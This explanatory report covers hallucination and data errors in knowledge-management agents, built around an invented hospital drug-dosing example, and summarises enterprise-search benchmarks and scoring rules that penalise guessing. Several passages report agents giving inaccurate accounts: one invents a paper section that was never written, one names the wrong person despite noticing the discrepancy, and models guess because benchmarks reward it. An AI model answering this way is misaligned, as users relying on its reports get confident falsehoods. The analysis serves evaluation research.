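# Hallucination and data errors in knowledge-management agents, and the checks used to catch them

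## What a knowledge-management agent does and how its answers go wrong

A knowledge-management agent is software that searches an organisation's documents, messages and databases in several steps, often together with published research, and writes one answer or report from what it finds. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible new text. The model's output determines which search tool runs next and with what query. Vendors sell these agents to companies and now to hospitals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, for instance, searches peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines along with the hospital's own policies and care pathways in Microsoft SharePoint (AJMC, 2026), and returns answers with citations.

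A knowledge-management agent's answer can be well written and cite sources but still be wrong. The model may have invented or distorted something, or it may have accurately repeated a source that was out of date or did not apply.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's agent for the starting dose of drug X for a patient with reduced kidney function. (The drug, the hospital and the figures are invented.) The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a patient whose kidneys work poorly often needs less. Three documents bear on the question:

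- the hospital's current protocol, with a starting dose of 5 mg for such patients, which is the right dose;
- an earlier version of the protocol, superseded but still on the shared drive, with 10 mg for the same patients;
- the abstract of a published trial that used 10 mg, in patients with normal kidneys.

The agent first plans by splitting the question into smaller tasks (find the hospital's dosing rule, find published evidence on kidney function) and writing a search query for each. Then it searches, and different stores need different kinds of search. *Orbit AI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system built for an imaginary software team. It had three tools: one matched documents to the query by similarity of meaning, one looked up task records in a database, and one fetched recent chat messages.

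A search often returns only a list of results. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets, from the fetch, which retrieves the full text of a page. Reading a page therefore takes an extra action, and an agent can skip it and work from the snippets. After reading, the agent condenses what it has found, then either searches again or writes the answer and attaches citations.

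A survey by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describes this loop mathematically. At step t, the model picks an action (search, reason, use some other tool, or stop) based on its working memory M_t, which at first holds only the user's question. The result of the action goes into the memory, which becomes M_(t+1). When the model chooses to stop, it writes its answer from whatever the memory then holds. A misleading passage that enters early stays available for the final answer unless something removes it.

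In the hospital, all three documents reach the working memory. The agent answers "10 mg, per hospital protocol" and links to the superseded version.

### How this differs from a chatbot and from a search engine

A chatbot without search tools answers from what its model learned in training. That knowledge stops at a fixed date and doesn't include the hospital's internal protocol. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by finding relevant passages and giving them to the model to use in its answer. Basic RAG searches once before answering, while an agent can look at the first results and search again.

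Gupta and colleagues compared the three arrangements on the same questions. On the 80 questions in the main test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 23% from memory, 60% with document search alone and 86% as an agent with access to documents, task records and chat. Most of the 23% came from correctly declining the 16 questions that had no answer in the workspace. On the 32 questions that needed more than one source, the model scored 0% from memory, 41% with document search and 84% as an agent. The workspace held only three documents of at most 120 words each, 16 tasks and 16 messages, and each question ran once, so the figures are only illustrative. The extra tools did little for a small model, Llama 3.2, which went from 51% to 53%.

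*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) points out that a conventional search engine only retrieves pages that already exist. A doctor who searched for drug X would see two protocols and a trial abstract side by side, probably with dates, and would have to choose between them. The agent chooses for her, and its answer may not show that there was a choice.

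According to *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's workplace agent can run several searches to resolve conflicting details, and it ranks sources by recency and quality. In a later help page, *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI still asks users to review the answer and any source links before they rely on it.

### Six errors

Small changes to the hospital agent's answer, or to the question, produce six different errors.

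Suppose the agent had written "start at 7.5 mg", a figure that appears in none of the three documents. This is fabrication, a claim that nothing in the agent's collected material supports. Yu and colleagues associate it with reports that have a prescribed structure, where the model fills a section from its training if the evidence leaves it empty. A reference can also be fabricated. "Start at 5 mg, per Renal Dosing Guideline 14" gives the right dose but cites a guideline that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats an invented reference as a failure in its own right, even when the claim next to it is true.

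"Start at 5 mg, as the trial showed" is a misattribution if the dose is correct and comes from a document the agent retrieved, but the citation points to a different one. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misattribution from fabrication with a two-stage test. The first stage compares a claim in the final report with the documents it cites. If those do not support the claim, the second stage checks everything the agent retrieved. The claim is a misattribution if any of that material supports it and a fabrication if none does.

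Distortion in a summary is harder to spot because most of the sentence is right. For example, "A trial found 10 mg to be a safe starting dose" leaves out that every patient in the trial had normal kidneys. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that summaries that paraphrase are more at risk of distortion than those that copy sentences from the source. Agents paraphrase often, and an agent that condenses its own notes several times may drop the qualifying phrase each time.

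The original answer, "10 mg, per hospital protocol", accurately repeats the figure in the linked document, but that document is a bad source.

An answer can leave out what the user needs even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent answers, "In patients with normal kidney function, a trial used a starting dose of 10 mg", and cites the trial correctly. The answer is accurate but useless because it omits the current protocol, which was in the agent's working memory. Zhan and colleagues count neglecting relevant retrieved evidence as a form of hallucination. They also describe agents that lose part of the question, such as a job search that ignores the user's requirement that the job be full-time. An agent that searched for "drug X starting dose" without mentioning kidney function would make the same mistake. The original answer also has an omission, because the agent had the 5 mg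 protocol and left it out. The six errors overlap, and one bad answer can contain several of them.

The last error is answering when the documents don't contain an answer. Suppose the patient is now on dialysis, which none of the three documents covers. "Start at 2.5 mg" would then be unsupported, even if the dose happened to be right. The agent should abstain, which means declining to answer and giving the reason, when the evidence is insufficient or the question rests on a false premise. Zhan and colleagues wrote test questions of this sort by taking solvable ones and altering a detail, such as a date, until nothing could satisfy all the conditions. Gupta and colleagues distinguish questions that have no answer from those whose answer is missing from the current workspace, as was true of some of their older questions. So "The hospital's files contain no dialysis dose" is a more useful reply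 than "there is no dialysis dose", which may be false.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

A statement is faithful if it agrees with the text it came from, whether or not that text is true, and factually correct if it agrees with the world. The hospital agent's answer is faithful because the document it cites is a hospital protocol that gives a starting dose of 10 mg for patients with reduced kidney function. The answer is still factually incorrect, because the right dose is 5 mg.

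An answer can also be correct but unfaithful to the sources the model was supposed to use. This would happen if a model ignored all three documents and produced "5 mg" from its training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with the Olympic Games. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo, which agrees with its data but is out of date. Another model reads a document that puts the 2024 Games in the wrong place. When the user asks what the document says, the model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document.

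Testing faithfulness requires only the answer and its evidence, while testing factual correctness requires a reference from outside the system, a point *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts from earlier work. Faithfulness is therefore far easier to test automatically, even though the patient needs the dose to be correct.

Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found no agreed definition of "hallucination" and warn that this makes studies hard to compare. Bang and colleagues would call the "Paris" answer a hallucination but not the "Tokyo" answer. For an agent whose answers people act on, it is more practical to define a hallucination more narrowly, as a statement that neither the sources the agent was given nor the facts support. The 7.5 mg dose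 and the claim that the trial showed 5 mg are both hallucinations in this sense. A wrong answer that faithfully repeats a wrong, outdated or inapplicable source, such as the hospital agent's 10 mg, is a data error. Making the model more faithful to its sources would not remove that error.

### Measuring support

To test whether an answer is supported, an evaluator first breaks it into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can judge true or false by itself. For example, "10 mg, per hospital protocol" makes two claims, that the starting dose for this patient is 10 mg and that the hospital's protocol sets this dose. The evaluator then checks whether a passage entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. An entailed claim can still be false if the passage is false.

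Liu and colleagues turned this into two measures, treating each sentence as one claim. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. They counted every statement about the outside world as needing a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they stand next to. A citation that supports only part of a claim also counts if the claim's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

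Suppose a longer answer about drug X makes ten claims, all of which need a citation, and carries twelve citations:

- Six claims have one citation each, and each citation fully supports its claim.
- One claim has two citations that each support half of it.
- Two claims have two citations each, all four irrelevant.
- One claim has no citation.

Seven of the ten claims are fully supported, so citation recall is 7/10, or 70%. Eight of the twelve citations help support their claims, so citation precision is 8/12, or about 67%. Both measures are needed because an agent could raise recall by attaching every document it has to every sentence, but precision would fall sharply.

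Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Suppose one citation fully supports a claim and a second supports half of it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) counts the second citation as precise. Liu and colleagues give it no credit, and *ALiiCE* (2024), which uses a language model to judge entailment, marks it as redundant. For medical answers, *MedCite* (2025) instructs the people judging support to read only the abstract of each cited article. If a claim states the dose for kidney patients and that dose appears only in the full text, they will mark the claim as unsupported even though the article supports it.

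None of these measures detects a data error. If one of the seven supported claims is "the starting dose is 10 mg" and it links to the superseded protocol, that claim still raises both scores.

### The checks between draft and decision

A validation layer is any check between the model's draft and the person or system that acts on it. Grounding comes before the draft and means designing the system so that its statements come from identified sources. An abstention rule stops the answer when those sources don't provide enough evidence. A claim check then automatically tests whether the cited or retrieved text entails each claim. Cross-checks compare the remaining claims with something outside the agent's own evidence, such as a second model, a drug database or a fixed rule on maximum doses. Finally, a person reviews the answer, in the hospital a pharmacist or the prescribing doctor. Heydari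 and Alavi found much the same components in the healthcare literature, although only five of the 21 sources they reviewed were empirical.

The residual error rate is the share of released claims or answers that are still wrong after all these checks. "10 mg, per hospital protocol" could easily be one of these errors. A claim check would pass the answer because the superseded protocol entails it. A grounding step that excludes superseded documents would stop it, and so would a dosing rule that takes kidney function into account. Without either, the error is caught only if the doctor opens the link and notices the date.

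## How scattered, outdated and conflicting sources lead to wrong answers

The hospital agent's "10 mg, per hospital protocol" came from a superseded file still on the shared drive. Most organisations' records make such errors more likely because staff spread facts across chat messages, meeting notes, tickets and policies, leave old versions in place when new ones arrive, and omit context their colleagues already know.

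### How current agents perform on workplace records

In *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions about a research group's records. To avoid exposing a real group's messages, they had people and AI coding agents carry out research projects together over Slack, a workplace chat application, and then edited the conversations. People wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The finished workspace has 15 channels and around 3,000 messages, with links to nine Google Docs and 14 GitHub repositories, which store code and the history of its changes.

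Of the 140 questions, 58 require the agent to find a specific fact, often by combining several sources. In another 48, the agent should abstain because the information doesn't exist, the question assumes something false, or the answer lies outside a period the user specified. To pass these, the agent must also identify the right reason for abstaining. The rest are 14 requests for summaries, such as material for a recommendation letter, and 20 questions about patterns of behaviour, such as who keeps taking credit for a colleague's work.

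The test covered 33 systems, each combining one of 24 models with one of eight harnesses, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. Each system attempted the questions three times. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' in 95.8% of 264 cases. The table shows pass rates in percent for four systems and for people.

| | Search (58) | Abstention (48) | Summaries (14) | Behaviour (20) | Overall |
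|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Antigravity) | 70.69 | 90.28 | 76.68 | 83.33 | 80.25 |
| Muse Wonder (Muse Code) | 81.03 | 62.50 | 71.42 | 80.00 | 73.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 71.84 | 75.00 | 70.42 | 73.33 | 72.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 62.07 | 54.17 | 65.67 | 60.00 | 60.48 |
| People with AI tools | 91 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 84.5 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score of any system, at 80.25%. Four others scored between 70% and 74%, and the remaining 28 scored below 66%. The human figure comes from only three researchers, who could use tools such as Claude Code, so it doesn't show what people achieve unaided. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from 77% to 92%, which includes Gemini 4 Argon's score. People had a clearer lead in search, where they averaged 91% and the best system reached 81%.

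The abstention scores differ more between models than the search scores do. With 48 tasks, each task is worth about two percentage points, and running the same tasks three times doesn't add new ones. The margin of error is roughly 8 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14 for GPT-6 Astra. The 36-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between Claude Opus 5.5 and each of the other two are only slightly larger than chance could produce.

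GPT-6 Astra scored low partly because of the order in which it presents information. Li and colleagues found that when GPT models are given a false premise, they tend to answer specifically first and mention only at the end that the answer rests on a different premise. GPT-6 Astra did this on 25% of the abstention tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 8%. A doctor who reads only the first line of such an answer could get the wrong dose and miss the correction.

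### The decisive document is not retrieved

A search tool usually returns a short list, often of ten documents, and the model receives nothing ranked lower. Company documents are hard to rank because so many of them resemble each other. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a document is to its ten nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.83 in the files of Onyx, the software company behind the study, and 0.69 in a collection of web pages.

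They then generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional company, wrote 500 questions with the help of language models, and compared three ways of searching. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in all three cases.

| Search method | Needed documents found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Similarity of meaning | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Agent exploring the folders with file commands | 55.8% | 60.6% |

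More answers were correct when the search found a larger share of the needed documents. Both keyword search and search by meaning found a smaller share as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to the full set. Sun and colleagues suggest that keyword search did better because the models behind search by meaning learn mostly from public text and have seen few project codenames or internal acronyms. The documents are synthetic, so the size of this advantage may differ at a real company.

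Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, had already identified retrieval as the main bottleneck. Their benchmark, HERB, simulates a software company with 530 employees and 39,190 artefacts, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and records of code changes. On its 815 answerable questions, the best agent, which used GPT-4o, averaged 32.96 out of 100. The researchers also made the search progressively easier. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the results were:

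- 25.41 when the agent searched everything;
- 41.86 when it searched only the material about the product in question;
- 76.55 when the model received all of that material at once, with no search;
- 85.76 when it received only the documents that held the evidence.

The jump from 41.86 to 76.55 is the clearest evidence for the bottleneck, because the same documents were available in both cases. The same change lowered GPT-4o's score from 43.41 with search to 38.84 without it, so the diagnosis applies to models that can use a very long input. GPT-4o's searches were also shallow. In 21 of 50 runs that Choubey and colleagues inspected, the agent used only text search, not its tools for looking up employees, customers or code changes, and it tended to rely on the first result.

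HERB's score of 33 and SlackBench's score of 80 can't be compared to measure progress. HERB averages a quality rating with a score for how well lists of names or links match the correct ones, while SlackBench mostly counts passes and failures. The questions, records, search tools and models also differ.

Retrieval gets even harder when part of the answer is inside the organisation and part is public, as with a hospital protocol and a published trial. *DRBench* (2025) tests this with 100 tasks in which an agent writes a report from a fictional company's files and the web. An agent running GPT-5 recovered about 37% of the facts the reports should have contained. Giving it the files directly, so it didn't have to find them in the company's applications, raised the figure only to about 39%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from failing to pick out the relevant facts in files the agent could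 already open.

None of the agents tested on *DRBench* found the required public information. One task asked how a grocery chain could use FSMA 204, a set of food traceability rules, to improve safety and customer trust. The company's files didn't mention the rules, and the agents searched the web for phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of "FSMA 204". People spot-checked the benchmark's files for contradictions, so it measures omissions and barely tests how agents handle conflicting sources.

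An agent can also stop searching too soon after it finds a relevant document. Li and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the last meeting between two collaborators. It found a meeting in one channel, saw no later one in the surrounding messages and answered, but there was a later meeting in another channel. The hospital's agent would make the same mistake if it found the 10 mg protocol, searched only its folder for a newer version and missed the current protocol in the pharmacy's folder.

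An agent can't tell from a single document whether information is the latest available, so it has to check everywhere a later record could be. The way it accesses the records affects whether it does this. When Li and colleagues gave seven agents the chat history as ordinary files instead of through a message-search tool, overall scores rose by an average of 7.85 points. The agents read more whole conversations and ran fewer keyword searches. GPT-5.5 improved from 55% to 72% on the search questions, although Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 72% to 67%.

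### An old version outranks the current one

Search by meaning ranks passages by how closely they match the query, so a document's score doesn't drop when a newer version replaces it. Suppose a hospital's 2021 protocol has a paragraph on "starting dose in reduced kidney function", and the 2025 protocol that replaced it puts the same information in a table. The old version might score 0.86 for similarity and the current one 0.82, so the old one would rank first.

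One remedy is to give newer documents a bonus. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, used a ranking formula of this kind for medical abstracts. Without its penalty for near-duplicates, the formula is approximately

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × recency,

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the results to 1 for the newest. The old protocol now scores 0.60 and the current one 0.87, which puts them in the right order. But suppose a chat message from 2026, in which a doctor mentions having started a patient on 10 mg, also turns up with a similarity of 0.80. As the newest document it gets the full bonus and scores 0.86. The current protocol is no longer the newest, so its recency drops to 0.8 and its score to 0.81. The message now comes first, even though a casual remark has no authority over a protocol.

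An agent can also give an outdated answer even when it retrieves newer information. In one SlackBench question, the agent had to say whether an experiment used the newer or the older version of some testing software. According to an early message, the newer version lacked a necessary option that an older project had. Later messages showed that the team had added the option to the newer version and run the experiment with that version. The agent retrieved these later messages too, but kept its first conclusion and answered "older".

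### Two sources conflict and the answer shows only one

When an agent retrieves two documents that disagree, how it should respond depends on why they disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine web search results each, had expert annotators classify how the results relate to each other, and defined how a model should respond in each case. The last column applies their categories to drug X, with some more invented sources.

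| Relation between the sources | Questions | Expected response | Drug X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | Two hospital documents both give 5 mg |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers | 10 mg for normal kidneys, 5 mg for reduced function |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Present the sides neutrally | Two trials in kidney patients favour different doses |
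| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest, perhaps mentioning the older | The 2021 and 2025 protocols |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source | A web page misprints the dose as 50 mg |

The hospital agent's sources showed two of these relations, outdated and complementary information, and its answer mentioned neither. Cattan and colleagues found that models generally wrote accurate, grounded answers but often didn't respond as the type of conflict required. Prompting the models to reason explicitly about possible conflicts improved the responses substantially, though many problems remained.

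Search snippets can make sources appear to conflict when they don't. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but researchers who read the full articles found that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. A system can also remove a real conflict before it reaches the model. One of the methods that *ConflictRAG* (2026) uses for comparison ranks the retrieved passages and gives the model only the top one, so the model answers without any passages that contradict it.

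To test the effect of conflicting documents, Sun and colleagues created near-duplicates of documents with certain facts changed and wrote 20 questions about them. Keyword search led to correct answers 90% of the time, the file-exploring agent 80%, and search by meaning 60%. The share of needed documents found followed the same order, at 82.5%, 72.5% and 55%. This suggests that many of the wrong answers came from missing one of the documents rather than from mishandling a visible conflict, although with only 20 questions, each answer changes the score by five points. The benchmark has no category for questions that ask for the latest document on a subject, which Sun and colleagues list as future work.

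The medical evidence is weaker. Javadi and colleagues took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines from the Australian regulator's patient leaflets. Five models answered them using research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, and the researchers compared the answers with the leaflets. Each model worked with three sets of five abstracts: the best matches for the question, the most contradictory and the least contradictory.

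Contradictory abstracts reportedly lowered the word overlap between answers and leaflets by an average of 18.2%, but the published scores for the five models show a drop of only about 12%. The least contradictory abstracts also lowered it, by about 9%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from replacing the best-matching abstracts with worse ones, with contradiction adding only a few points. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical correctness, since "start at 10 mg" and "start at 5 mg" share most of their words.

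Genuine misinformation was rare in the web results, with five cases in 458, so researchers often plant it. *ConflictRAG* includes a set of 500 questions. GPT-4o inserted factual, temporal or opinion conflicts into the sources for 375 of them and left the other 125 without any. People who checked a sample of 100 judged 91% of the insertions accurate. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly mixes outdated and deliberately false evidence into company-style documents. Planted conflicts give researchers a known right answer, but they may be easier or harder to notice than those that build up in a real archive.

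### Ambiguous names and units

People who work together use abbreviations that an outsider can't resolve. One SlackBench question asked for the title of a paper that a researcher, Marcus, had mentioned. The agent found his message, "reading the EM paper rn", but didn't work out what "EM" meant. The full title, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, was in another channel, which the agent opened twice. After more than 90 steps, it gave the title of a different paper discussed in the original channel.

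Names cause similar trouble. Some employees in HERB share a name by design, and its meeting transcripts identify speakers only by name, so an agent has to consult a separate directory to tell them apart. In a hospital, one drug may appear under a generic name, a brand name and an abbreviation, so a search for one may miss a protocol that uses another.

An answer can also go wrong when a number is separated from its date or unit. In a *DRBench* task, 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024, according to the company's files. Llama 3.1 405B reported the 85% without the date, and the graders gave it no credit. Units can be lost in the same way because retrieval systems often split long documents into passages. If a dosing table has "mg per kg of body weight" in its heading and the passage contains only a lower row, the model receives "0.1" with no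 unit. The right dose for a patient who weighs 50 kg is 5 mg, but the model might read the figure as 0.1 mg.

### A plan read as a completed fact

Workplace records contain many plans. Li and colleagues found that agents often take planning threads, to-do items and outlines as evidence that the work was finished. When asked what a paper's "threats to validity" section contained, an agent could invent its contents from nearby analysis files, although the team had proposed the section but never written it.

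A hospital committee's minutes might include the line "Agreed to set 2.5 mg for dialysis patients, pending approval." An agent could report this as "The hospital's starting dose for dialysis patients is 2.5 mg." The dose appears in a genuine, recent hospital document, but it isn't hospital policy.

A completed action usually leaves a trace in another source, which an agent can look for. One type of question in HERB asks which features a team discussed but never built. To answer it, the agent has to collect the proposals from chats and meetings and compare them with the record of code changes. Similarly, for the dialysis dose, an agent would check the approved protocols before describing the committee's decision as policy.

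### Controls on the sources

Organisations can prevent many of these failures by managing documents before an agent searches them. SlackBench, HERB and EnterpriseRAG-Bench did not test this, so the claim is based on how the errors arise rather than on measured improvements.

Each important document needs an owner, a named person or role responsible for keeping it correct. The hospital's old protocol stayed on the shared drive because removing it was nobody's job. An expiry date gives the owner a deadline for confirming, revising or withdrawing the document. If the owner misses the deadline, the system can stop using the document or show a warning beside it. Automatic removal is risky if the document is still correct, since the agent may then have no protocol and fall back on the trial abstract.

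Each document should be labeled as draft, current or superseded, and superseded documents should link to their replacements. The search tool can then exclude superseded versions before ranking results. This is more reliable than ranking newer documents higher, because a superseded protocol stays out of the results however well it matches the query. To answer questions about the past, such as what the protocol said when a patient was treated in 2022, the agent needs a separate way to search superseded versions.

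Authority labels can stop a chat message from outranking a protocol by giving approved protocols priority over committee minutes, and minutes priority over chat, regardless of date. Each passage has to reach the model with its label and the document's title, date and units, or the model will lack the information it needs to evaluate the text.

For the most important facts, an organisation can go further and keep each one in a single designated record. The hospital could store approved doses in a database, by drug and level of kidney function, and have other documents link to it instead of repeating the figures. The agent would then look up the dose rather than search for a paragraph about it. But a mistake in the database would affect every answer that depends on it, so changes need a second person's approval.

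Labelling every document is unrealistic. In the fictional company that Sun and colleagues modelled on typical businesses, chat and email make up almost 80% of the documents, while shared files and wiki pages make up about 6%. But protocols and policies are usually in the files and wiki pages, so a workable rule is to curate those closely and have the agent check claims from chat against other sources before stating them as fact.

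Some conflicts will remain, and the agent should report them. A better answer to the doctor's question would be "Start at 5 mg, according to the current protocol (2025). The 2021 version gave 10 mg. A trial also used 10 mg, but only in patients with normal kidneys." The doctor can then see which source the agent followed and why. Cattan and colleagues' findings suggest that prompting a model to consider possible conflicts would help it write answers like this. However, the model can report only conflicts among the documents it has retrieved.

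### Whether hallucination is mainly a data problem

Good curation prevents data errors such as the hospital agent's 10 mg. It would also remove most hallucinations if bad data were their main cause. That is harder to establish, and depends on how often models go wrong even when they are given correct, current sources.

The HERB results give a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 75 of 100 points when it had to search everything and about 14 when it received only the right evidence, so perfect retrieval would have recovered roughly four fifths of the loss. For GPT-4o the figures were 67 and 38, so perfect retrieval would have recovered less than half. The recoverable loss reflects failed searches and doesn't show that the data was bad, because the evidence was in the collection and the agent didn't find it.

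Choubey and colleagues also examined 50 questions on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero despite being given only the right evidence. In 32 cases the model reasoned incorrectly, in 16 it overlooked part of the evidence, and in two it gave no answer. A common mistake was to treat people discussing a product's previous release as if they had worked on it. Some of the errors are omissions rather than hallucinations, and models newer than the 2025 ones tested may make fewer of them.

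Models sometimes guess when a question has no valid answer, and cleaner data doesn't solve this problem. How often they guess depends heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 correctly handled all 20 of Sun and colleagues' questions about missing information, but passed only 22% of the abstention tasks in SlackBench, many of which contain a false premise. The questions don't explain the whole gap, because the tools also differed and SlackBench required the right reason for not answering.

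In one of those tasks, the user asked which experimental condition a researcher called Jordan had recommended dropping. The agent found the message in which Nancy made the recommendation and noted the discrepancy in its reasoning, but still answered that Jordan had made it. The record was accurate and the agent had read it, so better curation would not have prevented the error.

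## Why models answer without enough evidence, and how they can be made to decline

In the SlackBench task about Jordan, the agent should have declined to answer and pointed out the mistake in the question. Language models often fail to do this, partly because of how developers train and test them.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits a base model to a very large body of text, and post-training adjusts it to follow instructions and give more useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

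Their argument compares writing true statements with an easier task, recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. A base model gives every statement a probability, so an examiner can use it as a classifier. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

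err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where

- err is the probability that the model's own output is an error;
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid");
- |V| is the number of valid statements;
- δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

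A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will also write errors. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid statements to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.003. If the model misclassifies 30% of the test statements and δ is 0.02, at least 2 × 0.30 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 58%, of the birthdays it produces are wrong.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small because its goal is to improve the model's fit to the text. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve that fit.

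For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the bound depends on how many facts the text contains only once. Facts that appear once indicate how many others don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If sr is the number of such facts divided by the number of training examples N, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the second and third terms subtract about two percentage points. The base model would therefore get at least 18% minus δ of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, it would often misstate the dose of a drug its training text barely mentions, but rarely the dose of a common painkiller.

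### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about such facts. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

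Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, getting six right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. A developer who selects models by this score will choose the one that guesses. Search tools don't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for errors to existing benchmarks and stating it in the instructions. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

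p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

At t = 0.9, the penalty for an error is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. In the example with 100 questions, the model that abstains keeps its 70 points, while the one that guesses falls to 76 − 24 × 9 = −140. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 3 points at t = 0.75, although the 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.

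### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Kalai and colleagues argue that the bound makes hallucination inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it has a large δ because it doesn't reproduce the patterns of ordinary text. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the paper, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but maintains that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

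This reply is correct, but a system that abstained on every question would also never hallucinate, and it would be useless. A model's practical value depends on how many questions it can answer at an acceptable error rate, which in turn depends on how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Another objection concerns what the theory counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala treats anything in the model's training documents as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Neither version does much to explain data errors such as the hospital agent's 10 mg, which comes from a genuine document.

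The scoring rule also gives every error the same penalty, whether it is a tenfold overdose or a wrong publication date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but consider penalties based on real harm impractical for a general benchmark, because harm depends on the application and the user. A hospital knows how its system will be used, so it can set a higher confidence threshold for questions about doses than for questions about visiting hours.

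The evidence for the incentive is also incomplete. The survey of benchmarks shows that guessing scores better than declining to answer, but it doesn't measure how much of current models' hallucination results from developers pursuing those scores.

### Telling a model the threshold

If the incentive is the problem, stating the scoring rule in the prompt might help. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, giving short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

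The models' behavior depended on the wording and hardly at all on the threshold. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means the threshold has no effect, they scored 0.037.

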